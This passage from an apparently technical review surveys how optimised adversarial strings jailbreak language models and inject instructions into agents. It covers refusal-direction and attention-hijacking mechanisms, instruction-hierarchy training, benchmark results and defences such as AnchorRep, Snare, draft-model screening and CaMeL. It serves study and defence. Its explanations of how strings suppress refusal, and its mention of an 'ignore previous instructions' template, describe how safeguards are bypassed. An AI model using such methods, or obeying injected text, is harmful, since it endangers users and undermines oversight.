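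Arditi and colleagues also measured how an adversarial string affects activation along the refusal direction. They added one string that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat to 128 harmful requests. Activation fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. This fits the idea that a string makes a harmful request look harmless at the point where the model would otherwise start to refuse, but the researchers note that they studied only one string on one model.

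### What 10,000 strings per model showed

Ball and colleagues tested the idea at a much larger scale, using the 10,000 GCG strings they had generated for each of four open models. Similarity of meaning between requests explained little about which strings worked, so they also measured three other things: how strongly the request alone activates refusal, how far the string pushes the activations away from refusal, and how far it moves them at right angles to the refusal direction.

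The push away from refusal was the most consistent predictor of success. On all four models, strings with a stronger push succeeded more often, whether the researchers analysed the push alone or all three measurements together. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. If a string with an average push has a 1% chance of working on some request, the researchers estimate that an otherwise identical string with a push one standard deviation above average would have a chance of about 27% on Llama 2 but only about 3% on Llama 3.2.

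The evidence about requests is less clear. On its own, a request's refusal activation predicted success only on Vicuna. When the researchers controlled for the push and the sideways movement, requests that activated refusal weakly were easier to attack on Vicuna, Qwen and Llama 2, but there was no clear effect on Llama 3.2. The sideways movement helped attacks on some models and hindered them on others. Together, the three measurements explained between 19% of the variation in success (on Llama 3.2) and 69% (on Qwen).

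These correlations don't show that the push causes a string to work. The researchers measured it at the end of the request, just before the model answers. A model that is about to comply, for whatever reason, will probably have activations there that resemble those for a harmless request, so a large push could be a sign that a string has worked rather than the reason it worked. Arditi and colleagues' experiments make a causal role more plausible, since changing the direction changed refusals, but those experiments didn't involve strings that transfer.

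Ball and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they had a model reword the requests. Rewordings that activated refusal more were only slightly harder to attack, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so refusal activation accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation. The other kind changed the search itself. The results were broadly what would be expected if refusal activation affected success, but success rates stayed below 3%, and some versions did worse than the original. The experiments suggest that refusal activation has some causal effect on success, but probably a much smaller one than the correlations might imply.

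The same measurements may help to explain why strings transferred better from Llama 3.2, which the researchers consider the better aligned model, to Qwen than the other way round. For transfer to Qwen, success was again associated with weak refusal activation and a strong push. In the other direction, so few strings worked that the researchers found no significant pattern. A string may need to push harder to overcome strong refusal training, which would give it more than enough push for a weaker model. This explanation would also fit the results of the public competition between hand-written injections. But Qwen may just be easier to attack. Llama 3.2 was also the smaller model, with 1 billion weights to Qwen's 3 billion, so its greater resistance can't be due to size.

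### The last tokens before the answer

The refusal measurements don't show how a string changes the activations. A string can affect later tokens only through attention, the part of each layer that combines information from earlier tokens. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. When the adversarial string was added, these components went from drawing mostly on the harmful request to drawing mostly on the string, and they contributed much less to refusal.

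Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this effect in much more detail in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They generated 1,200 GCG strings on Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%, so some were fairly universal even though each had been optimised for a single request.

A few chat-template tokens sit between the string and the model's answer, marking the change of turn. The researchers took about 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the string to different parts of the text that followed, to find out how the string affects the answer. The attacks nearly always failed when the string was blocked from reaching the template tokens, but usually still worked when it was blocked from reaching the answer directly.

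The string's effect on the template tokens does more than produce the agreeing opening that GCG aims for. The researchers repeated the test with that opening already written at the start of the answer. For most strings, blocking attention to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks that had worked. The opening does seem to account for part of the string's success.

The researchers also tested whether this effect was enough on its own. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although the text of the prompt hadn't changed. Together with the blocking test, this is strong causal evidence that in Gemma 2 2B the string acts mainly through a handful of tokens just before the answer.

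To measure how much different parts of the input contribute at the last of these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a score they call dominance:

dominance = (part · total) / (total · total)

The total is everything attention adds to the token in one layer, and the part is what comes from the string (or from the request). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the string adds (3, 1), the request adds (0.5, −1) and everything else adds (0.5, 0). The total is then (4, 0), so the string's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 2/16, or 12.5%.

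GCG strings had about 1.5 times the dominance of other texts in the same position, including a hand-written jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little. This would explain why refusal activation falls, since the harmful content that normally triggers it hardly reaches the tokens where the answer begins. It would also explain why similarity of meaning matters so little, because a string that outweighs one request can probably outweigh others.

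More universal strings tended to have higher dominance, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern also held among attacks the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a consequence of success. An experiment on the search also suggests that dominance contributes to universality.

The researchers also weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens, without identifying which tokens belonged to the string. On a set of attacks chosen so that about 60% worked, this cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 points. The mechanism therefore matters on all three models, but the attacks that still worked may have relied on something else.

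These findings support a suspicion that safety training is shallow. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that alignment training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a string can bypass most of the training's effect by influencing only those tokens. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only GCG strings on models with at most 8 billion weights, and they didn't test whether dominance helps a string transfer to a different model.

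### When there is nothing to refuse

None of this explains the attack on LeChat, where Fu and colleagues' strings made the agent do something it would normally do on request. Even a plain-English instruction that openly asked for the same leak often worked, so the agent clearly did not refuse such requests reliably. A developer could make the model much better at refusing harmful requests with little effect on this attack.

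It is also unclear whether injection strings affect the refusal direction. In one of Hofer and colleagues' tests, the attacker wanted the agent to send an email that said "Hey, how is it going?", which would give a model almost nothing to refuse. Ball, Ben-Tov and their colleagues studied only harmful requests. An injection string might still dominate the model's attention just before the answer, leaving little for the user's request, but neither study tested this.

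According to Ye and colleagues, a model could resist an injection in two ways. It could correctly identify the text as tool output, and so ignore any instruction in it, however phrased. Or it could recognise a familiar attack from training, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. The second method works only on attacks that resemble the training examples, and a gibberish string that causes an ordinary action may resemble none of them.

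Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on recognising attacks. As described earlier, their classifiers tended to label text by how it sounded rather than by its role marker. They also found that the later a piece of text came in the conversation, the less the model's internal activity for it resembled that for a system message, and adding system markers made no difference. They tested open models with 20 to 120 billion weights, so the largest closed models may do better.

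### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the "instruction hierarchy", a kind of alignment training that addresses this problem directly. They made up conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict, and trained models to follow the source with more authority.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a recent version, which they used on OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. Each training task works roughly as follows:

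1. A high-priority message sets a simple rule, for example that the model must never reveal a certain PIN.
2. A second model writes a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It can test several drafts and see which ones work.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final draft several times, and a short program checks each answer against the rule.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that followed the rule more likely.

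The attacks get harder as training continues because the second model always tests its drafts on the latest version of GPT-5-Mini. Some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as a question about a password that isn't secret. Without these tasks, GPT-5-Mini could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

The training raised average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of prompt injections, robustness rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public test that includes injections it rose only from 88% to 91%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished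 version, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. The training also slightly lowered people's preference scores for the model's ordinary answers.

The rule behind this training may not fully cover an attack like the one on LeChat. In Guo and colleagues' definition, a model starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from highest to lowest priority. Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable replies. If they would leave none, the model ignores them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to add an image to the reply. A reply can include both the summary and the image, so by a literal reading of this rule, the model should add the image. To prevent this, the rule must give tool output no authority, as OpenAI's Model Spec does, and the model must learn to ignore instructions in tool output even when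 they don't conflict with any others.

This training also can't help when the user pastes the string in, as in Fu and colleagues' tests, because the string then has the user's authority.

### How well models keep to the ranking

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises two discouraging early evaluations, both from 2025. In IHEval, models performed much worse when instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority in the prompt hardly helped. In Control Illusion, models responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking of instructions.

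The most detailed recent results come from McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, who tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, models kept to the system's instructions against the user's in 84.6% of cases, but kept to the user's task against instructions in tool output in only 69.6%. They did well on similar tasks without a conflict, so most of the failures weren't due to a general lack of ability. The table gives results for five of the models:

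| Model | System over user | User over tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Grok's result shows that a model can protect the system's instructions well and still be fairly easy to mislead through a tool. The result for Qwen3-235B adds to the suspicion that some of the injections Hofer and colleagues transferred to it would have worked without the optimised strings. However, the tasks were different, and Hofer and colleagues' tests required the agent to complete the attacker's action correctly.

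Models resisted injected instructions to disclose information in 80.3% of cases, but instructions to change the format or language of the answer in only 49.8%. For GLM 5, an open-weight Chinese model, the figures were 90.8% and 38.0%. A model that reliably identified tool output would ignore a request to answer in another language as readily as a request to leak data, so the gap fits Ye and colleagues' view that models mainly recognise attacks that look dangerous. But developers may also have put less effort into preventing harmless changes of format, and a model may treat such a request as less clearly wrong.

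A warning about tool output in the system message helped some models a lot. Grok kept to the user's task in 31.0% of cases without a warning and 88.9% with a detailed one. It could evidently distinguish tool output from the user's instructions well enough to act on the warning, but often didn't by default. Qwen3-235B stayed at about 5% either way. Similar failures may therefore have different causes, and more training on priorities might help one model much more than another.

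These conflicts all used readable instructions. Neither McCauley and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues reports results for strings optimised on an open-weight model, so their figures measure how well models rank sources in general, but not how often such strings would make a model ignore that ranking.

### The case that training does help

Alignment training can still make a model harder to attack with adversarial strings, and the choice of method seems to matter. Meade and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons between answers resisted GCG far better than models that had only learned to imitate refusals. Ball and colleagues' strings also succeeded much less often on Llama 3.2 than on Qwen.

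*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the findings about refusal to design better training. It builds on evidence that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its tendency to refuse. One role-play jailbreak lowered refusal activation and left harmfulness activation high, while another attack, which reworded the request, did the reverse. Even when a model's activations hadn't marked the request as harmful, they often marked the answer as harmful while the model was producing it, but too late for the model to change course.

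HARC trains a model so that harmful content activates both directions together, in the request and in the answer. An attack that suppresses one should then fail unless it also suppresses the other. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with little effect on general ability. This is encouraging, but Chua and colleagues considered only attackers with black-box access. They also left gradient-based strings out of their analysis of how attacks work, because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them. That study covered only one string, so it is unclear whether optimised strings usually leave harmfulness activation intact.

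Another weakness in the evidence that training makes models robust to strings is that most of it comes from GCG. A model that resists GCG may only be resisting a mediocre search. For example, Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted stock attacks much better than it resisted Chen and colleagues' optimised suffixes. Some of Meade and colleagues' searches also ran out of time, so a longer or better search might have broken some of the models that looked robust.

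The same limits apply to the evidence that training is fragile. Ball and colleagues tested models with between 1 and 13 billion weights, and Ben-Tov and colleagues tested models with between 1.5 and 8 billion. Both relied on GCG, and neither tested a current closed model. If refusal in larger models depends on several directions, as the Qwen3 results suggest, a string that suppresses only one might not prevent refusal.

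## Defences and how to judge them

Besides alignment training, developers can change a model so that strings optimised on other models stop working on it, or check each prompt before the model answers. They can also assume that some strings will get through and limit what an agent can do when one does. The first two defences lower the attack success rate by an amount that depends on the attacks tested. Limits on the agent can rule out particular actions regardless of the string.

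### Moving a model away from its relatives

If strings transfer because models represent text similarly, a company could protect its model by making it represent harmful requests differently from other models. *AnchorRep* tests this idea by training a small addition to a model's weights, using 30 harmful requests, several hundred harmless texts and no adversarial strings. The training makes the model's activations less similar to those of another model, the anchor, whose weights stay fixed.

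The similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is different from the nearest-neighbour score described earlier. For each model, it takes the activations for a set of requests, subtracts their average, and makes a table K of how similar every pair of requests is. It then compares the two tables:

CKA = (K₁ · K₂) / √((K₁ · K₁) × (K₂ · K₂))

As before, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If each model represented each request as a single number, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two models' numbers. Suppose the anchor represents three requests as 1, 2 and 3. A model that represents them as 10, 20 and 30 has a CKA of 1 with the anchor, because only the scale differs. If training changes its numbers to 10, 30 and 10, the CKA falls to 0.

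Pushing representations apart can also ruin a model's ordinary answers, so the training also moves harmful requests towards the refusal direction and penalises changes in how the model handles harmless ones. For four of the five models in the study, it includes example refusals too.

The researchers tried about 2,000 GCG strings from 20 source models on each of the five. They also ran new GCG searches directly on each model, with and without the defence. The table gives attack success rates:

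| Model | Transferred strings, undefended | Transferred strings, defended | New search on the model, undefended | New search on the model, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 1.0% | 76% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 1.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6% | 0% | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3% | 0.4% | 42% | 10% |
| Phi-3-medium | 2% | 0% | 54% | 42% |

(The paper's own figures for Mistral, 36.6% and 1.1%, include strings optimised on Mistral itself.)

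Only Mistral had much transfer to prevent. The collection of strings also seems to have been weak against some of the other models. Its strings from Vicuna worked on 5% of requests to Vicuna, whereas the new search reached 86%. On a separate set of requests, the average success rate over the five models fell from 5.3% to 2.7%, but the rate on Qwen1.5 rose from 5.4% to 6.4%.

The last column shows that the protection depends heavily on keeping the defended weights private. The defence would suit a company that adapts a published model and sells access to the result, but it would do much less for an open-weight release, because attackers could optimise strings directly against the defended model.

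With AnchorRep, the loss in ordinary performance was fairly small. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. On harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose by 4 to 6 points on three models and fell on the other two. On another such test, however, Vicuna's refusals rose from 24% to 36%. Three older defences also cut transfer to Mistral to below 2%, but unlike AnchorRep, they turned 10% to 34% of its harmless answers into gibberish.

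It is less clear that moving the representations apart is what stops the strings. When the researchers left that part out of Mistral's training, no transferred string worked, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 32 percentage points higher. The other training goals were therefore enough to block the strings, and moving the representations apart mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. Measurements on undefended models also give the theory only mixed support. Strings transferred better between more similar models within a family, but worse between more similar models from different families.

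The earlier finding that less fully optimised strings often worked better on new requests comes from another experiment in *AnchorRep*. The researchers tested 15 strings from five source models on undefended Mistral, with requests that the searches had not used. Strings that had finished with a high loss succeeded 71% of the time, and the others 46%. But 15 strings is a small sample, and in a separate test that stopped searches at different points, strings from the longest searches succeeded slightly more often than those from the shortest (36% and 30%). Strings also hardly ever worked on new requests to Llama-3 or Vicuna, so the finding is mostly about Mistral, which is easily attacked. It still suggests that a developer who tests a defence only with the lowest-loss strings may miss some of the most widely effective ones.

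### Setting traps for the search

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to mislead the attacker's search for adversarial strings. They chose 100 "trap tokens" that rarely appear in ordinary text and trained models to draw the search towards strings containing them, which seldom work as attacks.

Suppose a string has a loss of 3.0, which means the attacker's target reply has a probability of 5%. The defence trains the model to give a loss of 2.58 or less when a trap token replaces one of the string's tokens, so a search would count the swap as an improvement. But the training also penalises any loss below 2.0 for a string with a trap token, which should keep the probability of the target reply below about 13.5%. The search makes some progress and then gets stuck.

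The training also shapes the gradient so that trap tokens look like the best replacements. It also raises the probability of a harmless reply that doesn't refuse above that of the harmful one. Some attacks stop as soon as refusal phrases disappear, so they would stop at this reply and wrongly report success.

Because the trap tokens are so rare, finding one in a prompt is also a sign of an attack. Du and colleagues count a successful attack as traced if the prompt contains even one. They tested five search methods on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 harmful requests per combination:

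| Search method | Success without Snare | Success with Snare | Untraced success with Snare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 35% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| A faster version of GCG | 30% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Genetic search | 46% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| A search designed for transfer | 69% | 30.3% | 0% |
| Local random search | 85% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Average | 53% | 8.3% | 1.0% |

The paper's main claim is that Snare lowers the attack success rate from 53% to 1%, but the 1% excludes every traced success. The 1% figure is right for a product that blocks all prompts with trap tokens. If the product only records them, the model still gives the harmful answer and the relevant figure is 8.3%. Blocking would also stop some harmless inputs, about 0.2% on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 but 5% on Vicuna.

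These tests used the same requests as the training. On 520 other requests to Llama-3, the local random search succeeded without being traced 0.2% of the time, compared with a 97% success rate when the defence was absent. This suggests the models had probably not just memorised the training requests. Scores on the general knowledge test fell by 0.7 to 4.2 points. On a test of science questions, scores fell by 2 and 4 points for two models and rose by 6 for Llama-3. The defence adds practically no delay.

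Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided them. GCG then had no untraced successes on Qwen2.5, even though only 1% of its strings contained a trap token, so the model resisted without help from tracing. But they report this test for only one search method on one model. For the search designed for transfer, tracing accounted for the whole drop from 30.3% to 0%, so the test is weak evidence of how well the 1% average would hold up.

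Snare might also make a published model less useful as a source model, but the evidence is mixed. Strings optimised on the defended Llama-3 worked on 8% of requests to four other open models, compared with 21% for strings optimised on the original. With Qwen2.5 as the source, the defence raised the rate from 10% to 14.5%.

### Screening prompts with a small model

Transfer can also help the defender. If a prompt that breaks a large model tends to break small ones too, a company could try each prompt on a small, cheap model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a filter that works like this:

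1. A very small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labels each answer as safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the answers are unsafe, which means at least four, the filter blocks the prompt.
4. Otherwise, the large model answers it, and the user never sees the drafts.

The filter can block a prompt even if only some of the small model's drafts are unsafe. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the filter blocks the prompt about 89% of the time. At 10% per draft, it blocks the prompt only 13% of the time. If a harmless prompt has a 1% chance per draft, the filter blocks it about once in 24,000 tries. Real drafts are not fully independent, because the same model produces all of them from the same prompt.

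Cai and colleagues tested the filter on attacks against three large open models. It missed an average of 57% fewer GCG attacks than Llama Guard 2 did when checking the prompt alone, but only about 8% fewer attacks from AutoDAN, which writes more readable text. It also missed an average of 17% fewer attacks than a check of the large model's finished answer, though the results varied so much that it probably did worse in some settings. All three methods accepted 98% of harmless prompts.

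The filter's main advantage is speed. It took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while generating and checking the large model's answer could take minutes on the researchers' hardware. As with perplexity filters, rejecting 2% of harmless prompts would still cause many false alarms if attacks are rare. The harmless prompts came from a general problem-solving test, so users who ask about sensitive subjects might have more of their prompts blocked.

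The results are weaker evidence about transfer than they may seem. One of the two draft models, OPT-125M, has no alignment training, so it may answer a harmful request unsafely whether or not the string affects it. This wouldn't matter for blocking jailbreaks, which are the only attacks the study covers. It would matter for prompt injections, because a draft that sends an ordinary email to a stranger contains nothing that a classifier for harmful content would flag.

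An attacker might also look for prompts that affect the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that differences between the models' tokenizers would make this difficult, but they didn't test this claim.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A string can't make an agent do something that the surrounding software doesn't allow. For example, when Mistral blocked external images in LeChat, it stopped leaks through those images for all strings, including ones that nobody had found yet. The block doesn't cover other tools that can contact an outside address, and users lose images they may have wanted.

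Narrow permissions limit an agent to the tools its task requires. An agent that summarises email has to read the inbox but doesn't have to send anything. Without a tool for sending, or any other way to contact the outside world, it can't leak a message no matter what an adversarial string makes the model write, though it could still give the user a false summary. It also can't reply to a message when the user wants it to. Letting the agent send email only to existing contacts would preserve more of its usefulness but wouldn't help if one of those contacts were the attacker.

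Developers can also require the user to confirm consequential actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file. This guarantees the user only a chance to stop the action. The software should show the actual recipient and amount, because a model under a string's influence might describe the payment misleadingly. Users who are asked to confirm every small action may start approving requests without reading them, including the important ones. Wang and colleagues point out that defences involving people also add delay.

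CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, goes further by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Suppose that a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the address in today's calendar entry:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the calendar entry. It writes a short program that finds the entry, extracts the address and sends the notes there.
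2. A separate model with no access to tools reads the entry and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before sending, the software checks a rule, for example that the notes may go only to people invited to the meeting.

An adversarial string in the calendar entry could completely control the model that reads it, but it couldn't add a step to the program, such as deleting a file. It could still make the model return the attacker's address instead of the real one, so the rule is necessary. Training a model to rank instructions makes it less likely to obey such a string, whereas CaMeL is meant to be safe even if the reading model obeys. The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write for each kind of data and action.

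CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so a string the user pasted into it would reach the planning model. The separation between the two models wouldn't prevent a leak in that case, but a rule about where personal data may go still could.

Defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads outside text are most limiting in tasks where the right action depends on that text. If a user says, "Do the jobs on the list in this file," a planner that can't see the list can't plan the jobs. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and argue that existing tests mostly leave them out, which favours defences that ignore or isolate outside text. They built AgentPI, a set of tests that includes such tasks, and tried eight defences of various kinds on it. None combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Defences that restricted the agent's actions often either needed up to three times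 the usual computation or refused tasks so early that the agent was of little use for complex work.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing a defence with strings made before it existed shows only whether it stops those strings. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for new ones that get past it. AnchorRep, for example, stopped every transferred string on Vicuna, but a new search on the defended model succeeded on 54% of requests.

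Which result matters more depends on whether attackers can obtain the defended model's weights. If they can't, the result for transferred strings is closer to the real situation. Even then, an attacker may know how the defence works from a published paper, and can try many strings on the product and keep the ones that succeed.

Most defences against prompt injection have not had even the easier kind of test with optimised strings. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used optimisation, 6 of them with gradients, but defences and benchmarks mainly used fixed templates, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Wang and colleagues warn that this creates a "false sense of security". Their survey covers papers found up to October 2025, so practice may have improved since. AnchorRep, Snare and the draft-model filter were all tested against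 optimised strings, but only in jailbreaks and not on agents.

Several research groups have found that defences with good published results failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked. A test with informed attackers is therefore much more convincing than one without, but it can still give false reassurance if the attackers are not very capable, as the early text searches on Vicuna did.

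A string that fails in all 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Du and colleagues used 100 requests for each combination of model and attack, so a 0% result in one of their tests doesn't establish that the true rate is zero.

### How a small success rate adds up

Even a success rate of 1% can be serious for an agent that encounters many adversarial strings. If each exposure independently has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in n exposures is

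1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

| Exposures | At least one success if p = 1% | At least one success if p = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

An exposure is one encounter with an adversarial string. An agent that reads 10,000 web pages, 100 of which contain such a string, has had 100 exposures. If a defence makes each exposure ten times less likely to succeed, the agent can have about ten times as many exposures at the same overall risk.

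The calculation fails if the outcomes are not independent. Suppose 1% of strings always work on an agent and the rest never do. If the agent receives the same string 100 times, the chance of at least one success is still 1%. A 1% average could also come from a few vulnerable tasks. In that case, an agent that does the same job every day might be compromised on the first day or never.

Dependence also affects how harm is spread across users. If 100 people's agents each read the same string, which works 1% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one person is affected, but probably only one or two will be. If all the agents respond identically, there is a 1% chance that everybody is affected, and otherwise nobody is. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but a company might find the second much harder to deal with.

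Success rates can also change over time. Attackers may learn from failed attempts and send better strings, making later exposures more dangerous than early ones. A developer who notices the first success may be able to block the string or remove the tool used in the attack, which would protect agents that read the string later.
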